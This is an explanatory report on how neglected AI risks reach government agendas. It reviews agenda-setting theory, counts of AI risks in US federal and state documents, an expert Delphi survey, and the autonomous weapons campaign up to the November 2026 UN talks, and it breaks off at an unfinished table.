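# How neglected AI risks move from expert concern onto government agendas

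## What it means for a risk to reach the government agenda

Agenda setting is the process by which some problems get serious attention from officials. Political scientists have studied it for more than fifty years, at first mainly in the United States and on subjects such as health care, transport and pollution. The same process now determines which dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) governments take up. Researchers have described several that official documents rarely mention, including harm from interactions between AI systems and the possibility that AI systems have interests that matter morally. A neglected risk is one that a body of experts rates as serious but that official documents rarely address. The experts may be wrong. Theories of agenda setting describe what happens to a warning after someone makes it, but they don't help determine whether the warning is sound.

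### From public concern to a binding rule

People use "on the agenda" to mean different things. Suppose parents have seen near misses at a dangerous road junction beside a primary school, and they complain to each other and then to the local newspaper. At this stage there is only public concern. The junction reaches the government agenda when the town's transport committee takes the complaints seriously enough to send an engineer to count cars. It reaches the decision agenda some months later, when the committee has drafted two options, a crossing with lights and a lower speed limit, and the council has scheduled a vote. The council votes for the lower limit and issues an order. The order is the first binding rule in this process, and it allows the police to fine drivers who exceed the new limit.

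The distinction between the parents' complaints and the committee's work comes from *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971). Cobb and Elder distinguished the "systemic" agenda, the broad set of controversies that people regard as legitimate public business, from the "institutional" agenda, the concrete items a particular body has scheduled for serious consideration, such as a legislature's calendar or a court's docket. They argued that institutional agendas always lag behind the systemic one because institutions have inertia, and that the lag grows during depression, war and technological change. They reasoned from examples and did not measure the lag.

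John Kingdon, an American political scientist, further divided the official agenda in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. His governmental agenda is the set of subjects that people in and around government are paying serious attention to at a given time, and his decision agenda is the smaller set they are about to decide on. A subject can spend years on the governmental agenda without reaching the decision agenda. An inquiry takes officials some time and commits them to little, whereas a vote usually leaves somebody worse off. Medical care, an example from Cobb and Elder, kept coming back to the US Congress through the 1950s and early 1960s before legislation passed.

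An issue doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. The town's engineer might have spotted the junction without hearing from any parents, and much technical regulation begins that way. Public concern can also reach officials on some subjects but not others. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, reports a 2024 study in which Daniel Schiff compared social media discussion of AI with attention in Congress. Public attention to AI led congressional attention only where people were discussing the economy. Discussion of AI's ethical implications had no such effect, even though policymakers were themselves paying more attention to ethics. Although this is one study of one legislature, it gives some reason to doubt that public worry about a moral question will by itself move officials.

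### Why policy stays still and then jumps

Any organisation can handle only so many problems at once, and existing ones already take up much of its capacity. Cobb and Elder pointed out that decision makers give priority to "older items", which are matters that earlier sessions left unresolved and programmes that need adjusting every few years, such as Social Security, the US public pension system. A new risk has to displace something that already has priority.

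Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones based their 1993 theory of policy change, punctuated equilibrium, on this scarcity. In their theory, long periods of little change are broken by short bursts of large change. The periods of little change come from a "policy monopoly", in which a settled group controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions may decide it. The monopoly weakens when outsiders bring a different understanding of the issue to another institution, such as a court or a rival committee. Once that institution takes an interest, the new understanding gains credibility and draws in more institutions, so gains that were hard to win at first can later come very fast.

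*Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) ties this to the daily work of officials through a model of budgeting that the sociologist John Padgett published in 1980. In Padgett's model, supervisors rubber-stamp minor requests and save their attention for major ones. Small changes therefore go through every year with almost no senior time spent on them, while a large change has to compete with everything else for that time. The model also includes a parameter for how confident analysts are in their own earlier estimates. New information barely changes an estimate when confidence is high, but can lead to a large revision once something has shaken that confidence. On this account, a sound warning may change nothing because officials still trust what they are already doing. Baumgartner adds that large change is also unlikely where no widely accepted alternative exists, however badly the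 present policy performs.

Researchers test the theory on budgets, which governments record every year in the same unit. For each category of spending they compute the yearly change,

(this year's spending − last year's spending) ÷ last year's spending,

and then count how often changes of each size occur. If budgets moved only through many small, independent adjustments, the counts would form the familiar bell shape of a normal curve. They do not. Baumgartner plotted about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008, almost 4,000 yearly changes in all. The vast bulk lie between a cut of 5 percent and a rise of 15 percent, in one tall, narrow peak. But very large changes are also far too common for a normal curve, and the increases ran so high that he had to bunch the most extreme at 150 percent to fit them on the chart. A normal curve puts a change five standard deviations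 from the average at about one in 1.7 million observations, so a set of 4,000 should contain none.

The same shape appears at other scales. Baumgartner found it in seventeen broader categories of spending, and again in the total federal budget from 1791 to 2010, where 197 yearly changes include three falls of more than half and five rises of more than 150 percent. Wars account for many of the jumps in the total, but they explain much less after 1947, when the total was remarkably steady while individual categories kept changing sharply. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) extends the finding to many Western democracies, whose budget changes follow a power function. Under such a function, doubling the size of a change divides its frequency by a roughly constant factor, so huge changes are rare but never practically impossible.

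This is strong evidence about how policy changes in general, but weak evidence about any particular case. The counts pool all years and programmes, so they show that jumps happen but not which programme will jump next, or when. They also measure only spending, so they can miss a binding rule, which may cost the government almost nothing. Still, twenty quiet years on a subject predict the next year less reliably than they seem to.

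In a 1972 article on environmental concern, the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in public interest. At first, specialists are worried about a problem but the public is not. The public then discovers the problem with alarm and is confident that society can solve it quickly. Next, people realise how large a burden a solution would impose, and that some of it would fall on those who benefit from the current situation. They grow discouraged or bored, and interest declines. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals. It does not always return to where it started, because agencies and programmes founded while interest was high tend to survive the decline.

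Critics argue that Downs posited too many stages and overlooked issues that hold attention for decades. The cycle is best read as a common pattern rather than a law. In the United States, the government has tended to create and reorganise agencies on an issue most often when public concern peaks or just after, so anyone who starts looking for a remedy only once the public is alarmed has little time.

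### Problems, remedies and politics

Kingdon wanted to know why an idea that has been around for years suddenly gets attention. He drew on 23 case studies and on 247 interviews, held between 1976 and 1979, with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. He started from the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, in which an organisation's problems, solutions and participants move separately and meet partly by accident. In his version, now called the Multiple Streams Framework (MSF), three streams run through government more or less independently.

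In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to act on. An indicator such as a yearly count of deaths, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event may persuade them. A focusing event is a sudden occurrence, such as an accident, that draws public and official attention at once. In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and rework remedies over long periods, often out of public view. Those that survive tend to look technically feasible, affordable and compatible with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest group pressure and who holds office.

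A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable remedy and favourable politics coincide. Someone usually has to connect them, and Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in attaching a remedy to a problem. At the school junction, the casualty figures may have been bad for a decade, and the engineer may have had a drawing of a crossing for half that time. Then an election brings in councillors who campaigned on child safety. A parent who knows about the drawing, and has pestered both the engineer and the candidates, now has a few months to get the crossing approved. Without the drawing, the council would spend those months commissioning one, and by the time it was ready, the council might be busy with the budget or a flood.

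AI policy offers an example of a problem getting attention without a matching remedy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied the framework to 63 US federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found that broad statements about ethics often did not lead to specific proposals. He suggests that some possible remedies looked technically infeasible or clashed with accepted values. He acknowledges that these explanations are tentative, since documents don't show why an administration left things out.

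Kingdon's account ended when an issue reached the agenda. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer extended it with a second joining of the streams, for the stage at which governments decide. In Signé's summary, the first or "agenda" window brings a problem and a remedy together in a proposal, and the second or "decision" window depends on politics, including party numbers, vetoes and bargaining. Signé also reports a 2024 revision by Øvald, in which the first window produces only a commitment to act and the proposal is still to be written. In both versions, someone who is good at getting an inquiry started may not be the right person to assemble a majority.

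### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

The main objection to the framework is that it explains outcomes too easily once they are known. A historian can always find a problem, a remedy and some favourable politics behind a law that passed and conclude that a window was open, or conclude that the window was shut if the law failed. Part of the reasoning is also circular. The agenda is defined as the conditions that officials treat as problems, so the claim that an item got there because officials saw it as a problem is almost true by definition. Inconsistent usage adds to these problems. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, quotes a review of more than 300 articles from 2000 to 2013, which concluded that researchers who use the framework's vocabulary "do not all share the same definition of concepts."

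Its defenders have responded by stating in advance what an observer should see. Herweg and colleagues defined the framework's terms for parliamentary systems and derived falsifiable hypotheses from them. Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis, whose propositions Signé summarises, listed measurable signs for each stream, such as a sudden movement in a social indicator, an acceptable budgetary cost, or a governing party that "owns" the subject and faces little organised opposition. The core hypothesis is that a change in the agenda becomes more likely when a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes. Evidence that issues with all these advantages advance no more often than issues without them could count against it.

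Researchers do not necessarily run that test. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg count the new hypotheses among the framework's important advances, but their summary of the paper in Heidelberg University's *The MSF turned 40* adds that scholars must use these tools, and use them rigorously. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, covering 66 countries. That count shows how popular the framework is, but a real test must include issues that failed as well as those that succeeded, and the failures leave fewer records.

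The replies rebut the charge that the framework is untestable, but they don't make it a forecasting method. An analyst can use it to identify which condition a risk currently lacks, perhaps an indicator or a remedy that an agency could administer. The analyst can't use it to predict when an election or an accident will supply the rest.

### Four dates and two lags

This report compares risks using the same four dates for each. The last column of the table illustrates them with invented years for the school junction.

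| Date | What counts | The junction |
|---|---|---|
| First credible expert warning | The earliest public statement by people with relevant expertise that names the harm and gives evidence or reasoning others can check | 2011: a road-safety engineer publishes a survey |
| First official assessment | The earliest inquiry, study or report in which a government body examines the risk | 2015: the town counts traffic |
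| First hearing or bill | The earliest legislative hearing on the risk, or the earliest bill that addresses it | 2016: the committee hears witnesses |
| First binding rule | The earliest legally enforceable requirement aimed at the risk | 2019: the speed limit takes effect |

The agenda lag is the time from the first credible expert warning to the first formal government attention, which can be an official assessment, a hearing or a bill. The rule lag is the time from the same warning to the first binding rule. For the junction, the agenda lag is four years and the rule lag is eight, including those four. A voluntary code does not end the rule lag, and neither does a general law that happens to cover the danger. A bill ends the agenda lag even if it dies in committee, because it shows that a legislator has formally raised the risk, though it may be little indication of whether a decision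 is near.

These definitions leave room for judgement, mostly in choosing the start date. Moving the "first credible" warning back by ten years adds ten years to both lags, and hindsight encourages this because people search for overlooked early warnings once a danger turns out to be real. The lags also depend on the country being measured, because a warning published in one country can be read in any other, but a rule usually binds only where it was made. A risk that no rule yet addresses has no rule lag, only a waiting time so far, so averaging only the completed cases will make governments look quicker than they are.

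## How much attention AI risks get in official documents

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recently counted how many US federal documents mention each of 24 AI risks and surveyed experts on how much harm each risk could do. The results support calling some of these risks neglected. For AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, the results show only that federal documents do not mention it.

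### Counting mentions

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents came from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. AGORA holds most federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, most executive orders on AI, and some agency papers. The study's 24 risks came from another MIT project, the AI Risk Repository, which sorted the dangers in dozens of earlier lists into types such as discrimination, fraud and environmental harm.

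Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each document on each risk. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk and 2 if it mentioned it in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A score of 3 required measures with clear procedures, usually described in a paragraph or more. The document also had to address the risk itself, so a bill that set up an oversight board did not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explained how oversight might fail.

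Two fractions summarise the scores:

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ 684

depth = documents that treat it in detail ÷ documents that mention it

System security, meaning weaknesses in AI systems that an attacker could exploit, appears in 332 of the 684 documents, more than any other risk. This is a breadth of 48.5 percent. Only 73 of those 332 documents treat it in detail, a depth of 22.0 percent. Multi-agent risk, meaning harm from the interaction of several AI systems, appears in nine documents, a breadth of 1.3 percent. One of the nine treats it in detail, a depth of 11.1 percent. AI welfare appears in none, so its breadth is zero and its depth is undefined.

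Depth means very little when the counts are this small. If the model had graded one more of the nine multi-agent documents as detailed, depth would have doubled to 22 percent, the same as for system security. Some misgrading is likely, because the researchers chose the model after comparing several with expert human reviewers on only six documents. Breadth is less sensitive to such errors. If the model had overlooked multi-agent risk in nine of the other 675 documents, the true count would be twice as high, but breadth would still be under 3 percent.

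Official documents usually treat every risk on the list briefly. No risk reaches a depth of 50 percent. Exposure to toxic content has the highest depth, at 44.7 percent, based on just 38 mentions. Only four risks have a breadth above 30 percent: system security, governance failure, unreliable performance, and competitive dynamics (the danger that a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems).

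### What the count leaves out

AGORA mostly excludes laws that apply to AI without being about it. For example, lending law applies to a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers, and fraud law applies to a fraudster who clones a voice. Older rules may therefore give adequate protection against a risk that has few mentions, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. The count also omits state law, including statutes on whether an AI system can be a legal person. It ends on 20 January 2026, so it doesn't include any response to that year's incidents involving AI agents.

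The count gives every federal document equal weight. A bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute in force, and a major executive order counts as much as section 14 of a flood-forecasting act, which sets up a hydrology fellowship and lists AI as a possible research priority. The count is therefore a poor guide to how strictly the government regulates anything, but a better guide to its agenda, which includes bills that fail.

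Because of how the categories work, the count of nine documents probably also understates how much federal writing bears on multi-agent risk, though nobody has measured by how much. Officials who worry about AI agents spreading an attack from one network to another might write about it under cybersecurity and never use the words "multi-agent". The model could have classified such a passage under system security alone.

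### How serious experts think the risks are

To measure expert concern, the MIT group ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see the whole group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the panels differed in size: 163 people claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems, 109 in multi-agent risks, 48 in AI welfare and 34 in environmental harm.

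Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is the average number of points given to that level. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. If they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, it was still at least 5 percent for every risk.

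These numbers are probably too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also lower than the word suggests. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial minimum from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths have produced probability estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

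The ranking may be more useful than the levels, although a different group of people rated each risk. The table lists the five risks the panel judged most severe alongside the federal count.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
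| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 21 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 13.3% | 27.5% |

(The appendix to the federal study prints the definitions of cyberattacks and fraud under each other's labels, so the count of 112 for cyberattacks could belong to fraud, which has 160.)

Power centralisation, the concentration of power and wealth in the hands of whoever controls advanced AI, is the most clearly neglected risk in these documents. The panel put it among the gravest risks, yet only 21 documents mention it and only one treats it in detail. Environmental harm is similarly neglected, with only two federal documents treating it in detail. Its estimated chance of catastrophe was still 12 percent with precautions, although fewer experts rated this risk than any other.

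Multi-agent risk also fits the definition, but the evidence of concern is less striking. It shares the 5 percent minimum that applies to all 24 risks, and Hung and colleagues report that experts agreed that several sectors of the economy are highly vulnerable to it. In written comments, one expert feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents but depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Another thought that multi-agent systems mostly make other risks worse, and that transparency and controls on deployed systems could deal with much of the problem. If the second expert is right, some of the documents on security and weapons already cover part of multi-agent risk.

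This evidence doesn't settle whether AI welfare passes the test. The scale listed ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, none of which could happen to an AI system. Experts were instructed to adapt the column for human and civil rights instead, which they found hard. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the welfare ratings out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

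The experts disagreed widely in their comments. One saw more than a 99.999 percent chance that there is nothing to worry about, but thought that otherwise the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Another expected the harm to come from people making bad decisions because they wrongly believe that AI systems have welfare. A single severity score cannot represent both worries, because they call for opposite policies.

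The panel also gave officials no obvious place to start. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent. The ranking also depended on how the question was worded. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

### Sectors with high exposure and little coverage

The same experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors of the economy is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Hung and colleagues compared those ratings with the documents by computing, for every pair of a risk and a sector,

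gap = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − (documents mentioning both ÷ documents mentioning the risk).

The first term converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, experts considered the finance sector extremely vulnerable to fraud, a rating of 5, which converts to 1. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20 percent also mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. To get one score per sector, the researchers squared its 24 gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. They also calculated a version that accounts for depth, so a sector with many passing mentions gets less credit.

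Finance and health care had the widest gaps in that second version. Finance appears in 93 of the 684 documents, compared with 415 for national security and 392 for the rest of public administration, even though the typical expert rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks. Officials have evidently written most about AI in their own work. But finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated sectors in the country, mainly under general laws that AGORA excludes, so the gaps may reflect the archive's scope more than how well bank customers and patients are protected.

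The scores are useful only for ranking sectors. Almost every gap is positive by construction, since nobody expects each document on a risk to name every sector the risk threatens. AI welfare also distorts the scores. No document mentions it, so its full vulnerability rating goes into every sector's score, even though the Delphi researchers set these ratings aside as unreliable. Hung and colleagues also published a version of the scores without AI welfare.

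### Federal attention before 2021

The political scientist Daniel Schiff studied 63 US federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, before chatbots became popular, and found few specific proposals on ethics. The accidents, events and statistics that the documents cited as evidence of a problem mostly concerned economic benefits and competition with other countries. Very few concerned social harm. In Kingdon's terms, the ethical problems had few indicators or focusing events behind them.

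Among ethical subjects, privacy, transparency and trust received considerable attention, though often on the grounds that more people would buy AI if they trusted it. Fairness, inequality and human rights received somewhat less. Schiff also found that nearly all the documents called for the public to take part in decisions, but most of their concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

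The second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), examines whether public discussion of AI influences discussion in Congress. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 posts by members of Congress, and sorted them by whether they presented AI as a matter of economic innovation, ethics or international competition. He then used time-series models to test whether one group's past posting helped to predict the other's. The public "leads" Congress if a rise in public posts regularly comes before a rise in congressional posts.

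The public led Congress in discussing AI in general and innovation, but not ethics. That exception is less surprising given that about 5 percent of the public's posts about AI presented it as an ethical matter, compared with 28 percent of posts by members of Congress.

Schiff cautions that his methods can only hint at whether one group's attention causes the other's. If a news story reached the public on Monday and a congressional office on Thursday, for example, the models would show the public leading even if neither group had noticed the other. People who post about AI on Twitter are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and a post takes a politician far less effort than a hearing or a bill. The study is best read as evidence about what politicians talked about in those three years.

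### State committees

Many US states have set up committees to study AI before legislating, and their reports include some of the deliberation that finished bills leave out. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published a report. Fifteen of the 18 cited responsible governance as a reason for their work, eleven cited economic growth, and ten cited improving government services.

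The researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in nine areas, with 0 for no discussion, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantial discussion. With 18 reports, the maximum total was 36 each for benefits and risks in any area. In government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21. In health, the scores were 23 and 17. In agriculture, the committees described benefits but no risks. A committee whose task includes attracting AI business has an obvious reason to discuss benefits more than risks, but the study did not test that explanation.

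They then compared the reports with the research literature, using the same 24 risk types as the MIT studies. The two were close on familiar harms. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 percent of the reports and 70 percent of the research papers, and misinformation appeared in 44 and 46 percent. The gap was wider for more extreme dangers. Cyberattacks and weapons appeared in 13 percent of the reports and 57 percent of the papers. None of the state reports discussed AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, while 48 percent of the papers did.

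The comparison is somewhat tilted in the researchers' favour, because the papers came from a collection chosen for listing risks, while a committee also has to cover topics such as school software and tax revenue. Even so, the result is consistent with the federal count for this last risk, which appears in 38 of the 684 documents. The Delphi panel estimated about a 17 percent chance that this risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions.

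## How experts and advocacy groups choose which risks to promote

Officials usually hear about a danger from advisers they trust or from organisations that campaign on it. Researchers describe far more dangers than either group can promote at once, so many drop out before any government considers them. Political scientists have mostly studied the advisers and the campaigners separately, but both bodies of research help explain the history of autonomous weapons. United Nations (UN) talks took up this AI risk within a year of the launch of a campaign against the weapons, but there is still no treaty.

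### Expert communities

Governments sometimes have to make policy on a subject so technical that they can't tell where their own interests lie. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that they may then turn to an "epistemic community". Its members are recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, and standards for judging evidence, and who work towards a common policy.

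Shared causal beliefs and tests of evidence distinguish such a community from a lobby. In one case from the special issue, on whaling, scientists who study whales dealt with both the industry's managers and environmental campaigners. According to Haas, experts would withdraw from the debate if evidence contradicted their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Withdrawing would be hard for people who have spent their careers on a subject. Haas points to scientists who resisted pressure, including industry scientists in the ozone dispute who kept to their findings against their company's immediate economic interest, but admitting an error is harder than standing by a finding.

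To qualify, members of a profession must also agree on what policy should achieve. Economists as a whole share methods but not policy goals, while a school such as the Keynesians could qualify because its members share both.

Experts gain influence when officials are unsure what to do. These officials can often list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Even then, they may not ask for help until a crisis, or a scientific finding that reaches the news, disrupts their routines. The experts explain what is causing the problem, which may change what a government thinks it wants, and they rule out some remedies as unworkable. If some of these experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view can outlast the crisis.

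Officials may also consult experts for political reasons. Some want support for a policy they have already chosen, or someone to share the blame if it fails. Haas notes that they may use statistics to justify waiting until the problem is somebody else's responsibility. He adds that experts brought in for such reasons sometimes take the policy further than the officials intended.

The studies in the special issue tested the theory by comparing officials' beliefs over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Their topics included nuclear arms control, food aid and banking regulation. These comparisons are better evidence than a single success story, but the results were mixed. In John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts reached agreement only in areas away from the main political fights. Haas himself accepts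 that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve.

In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) complained that most research on epistemic communities still concentrated on groups of scientists and examined single cases. A single case can show how experts persuaded a government, but not how often governments ignore experts who agree with each other.

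### Why leading organisations turn issues down

Many warnings reach officials through campaigners, and campaigners are selective too. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Charli Carpenter (2011) observed that campaigns since the early 1990s had won bans on particular weapons, while at least as many comparable weapons had attracted no campaign. She traced much of the difference to a few highly connected "gatekeepers", well-known organisations whose decision to adopt an issue leads others to take it seriously. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) are gatekeepers in arms control.

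Carpenter developed the argument in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), using surveys, focus groups and the websites of campaigning organisations. The websites show which issues each organisation publicises and which other organisations it links to, so a researcher can identify the central organisations without relying on reputation. The surveys and focus groups show what people in the field think about issues missing from those websites. Carpenter also followed three attempts to win over gatekeepers. One sought compensation for civilians harmed by lawful military attacks, one opposed infant male circumcision, and one concerned autonomous weapons.

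She found that senior staff consider how serious a harm is, but that a serious harm is often not enough. They also ask whether the issue fits their organisation's mandate. Health organisations and human rights organisations can all reject an issue on the border between their fields, because each kind thinks it belongs to the other.

Staff are also wary of an issue that would compete with an ally's campaign. A campaign against infant male circumcision, for example, would have conflicted with the work of health agencies that were promoting male circumcision to prevent HIV. Staff are more willing to consider an issue that a trusted colleague brings to them. They think about how an issue would affect their reputation, too. An organisation that needs defence ministries to believe its reports from war zones could damage its credibility by campaigning against something that sounds like science fiction.

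In a related article, *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues reported that focus group participants named five kinds of influence on their choices, but kept returning to two when they discussed specific issues, the qualities of the issue and relations within the network. Some of this evidence is people's own account of why they said no, and few would volunteer that they disliked the person asking. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by merit or popularity alone. As Carpenter wrote in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, campaigners chose autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist and which the public had barely heard of, over depleted uranium munitions and remotely piloted drones.

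Gatekeepers may matter less now. In a doctoral thesis on civil society and international organisations, McTernan finds that a few large organisations no longer dominate, and that technology has given national and local groups more chances to be heard. That makes it easier to publicise an issue without a gatekeeper's help, though a small group may still need a well-known ally to get a meeting with a foreign ministry.

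### Autonomous weapons before the campaign

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow published an early and influential argument against such weapons. He reasoned that war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, its programmers might not have been able to foresee the decision, its commander would not have controlled it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong. Other researchers can check each step of his argument, so it counts as a credible warning under this report's definition, although earlier warnings may also qualify.

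In 2009 several roboticists, philosophers and other specialists founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to call for international action. They had expertise and a common aim, as Haas's theory requires, but they had little access to officials and no gatekeeper. According to Carpenter, organisations such as Human Rights Watch neglected the issue from 2004 to 2012, despite lobbying by supporters of a ban.

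That changed in October 2012, when, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a joint campaign. They included the robot arms control committee, Human Rights Watch and the Nobel Women's Initiative. Jody Williams, who chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative, had shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines and was married to the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division. Her connections illustrate Carpenter's point about personal and organisational ties.

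In November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It cited predictions by military and robotics experts that such weapons could be 20 to 30 years away. States had set a precedent in 1995, when they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. The coalition launched its public campaign in April 2013, demanding what Robohub's *Stopping the deployment of "killer robots"* (2013) described as a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban".

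The sequence fits Carpenter's theory well, and she chose the case before she could know its outcome. She wrote in 2012 that she had followed autonomous weapons since 2007, when no major organisation had adopted the issue. Other organisations joined readily once Human Rights Watch took the lead. But no one could have used her theory in 2007 to predict that the change would come in 2012.

It also doesn't explain everything governments did. Two days after Human Rights Watch released its report, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officials must have started drafting it long before the report was released. A UN investigator of unlawful killings had also raised the subject in a 2010 report to the General Assembly.

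### From the first UN meeting to November 2026

In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, states agreed to discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They held the first meeting in May 2014. The agenda lag, counted from Sparrow's paper, is three years if the investigator's 2010 report counts as official attention, and about seven if official attention requires a meeting of governments.

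Progress after that was slow. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) asked governments to set up a more formal expert group in 2015, with the eventual aim of negotiating a protocol, which would add to the convention and bind the states that accepted it. Governments created the group at the end of 2016. They endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019, but in 2021 they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

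They tried again in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

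Magnus Løvold (2026) traced changes to the draft through the last night of negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Delegates who wanted a treaty first gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted "an instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions had gone.

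Nineteen years after Sparrow's warning, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss ambassador who presided defended this outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

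According to activists cited by ABC News, armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not widely. If they are right, the experts' forecast of 20 to 30 years was too long, and a strictly pre-emptive ban is no longer possible.

Campaigners could still seek a treaty among willing states, outside the consensus rule, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did in 1997 and 2008. Løvold argues that states serious about autonomous weapons must now look outside the convention. But neither Russia nor the United States joined those two treaties, so a similar agreement on autonomous weapons might well leave out the countries whose weapons worry campaigners most.

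### The Shiffman and Smith framework

In *Generation of Political Priority for Global Health Initiatives* (2007), Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith proposed eleven factors that affect whether a global health issue gains political priority, by which they meant attention from leaders, backed by resources in proportion to the problem. They grouped the factors into four categories: actor power, ideas, political context and issue characteristics.

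Shiffman and Smith developed the framework by studying the Safe Motherhood Initiative. International agencies launched it in Nairobi in 1987, when about 500,000 women a year were dying from complications of pregnancy and childbirth. Shiffman and Smith searched archives and interviewed people connected with the initiative, and found that it was still at an early stage after twenty years. Its supporters had disagreed about the remedy. Many had first favoured training traditional birth attendants and screening women during pregnancy, but others argued that women with complications would keep dying without emergency care. No single organisation had the authority to settle the dispute.

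The table summarises that case and applies the same categories to autonomous weapons.

| Category | What it covers | Maternal deaths, 1987–2007 | Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
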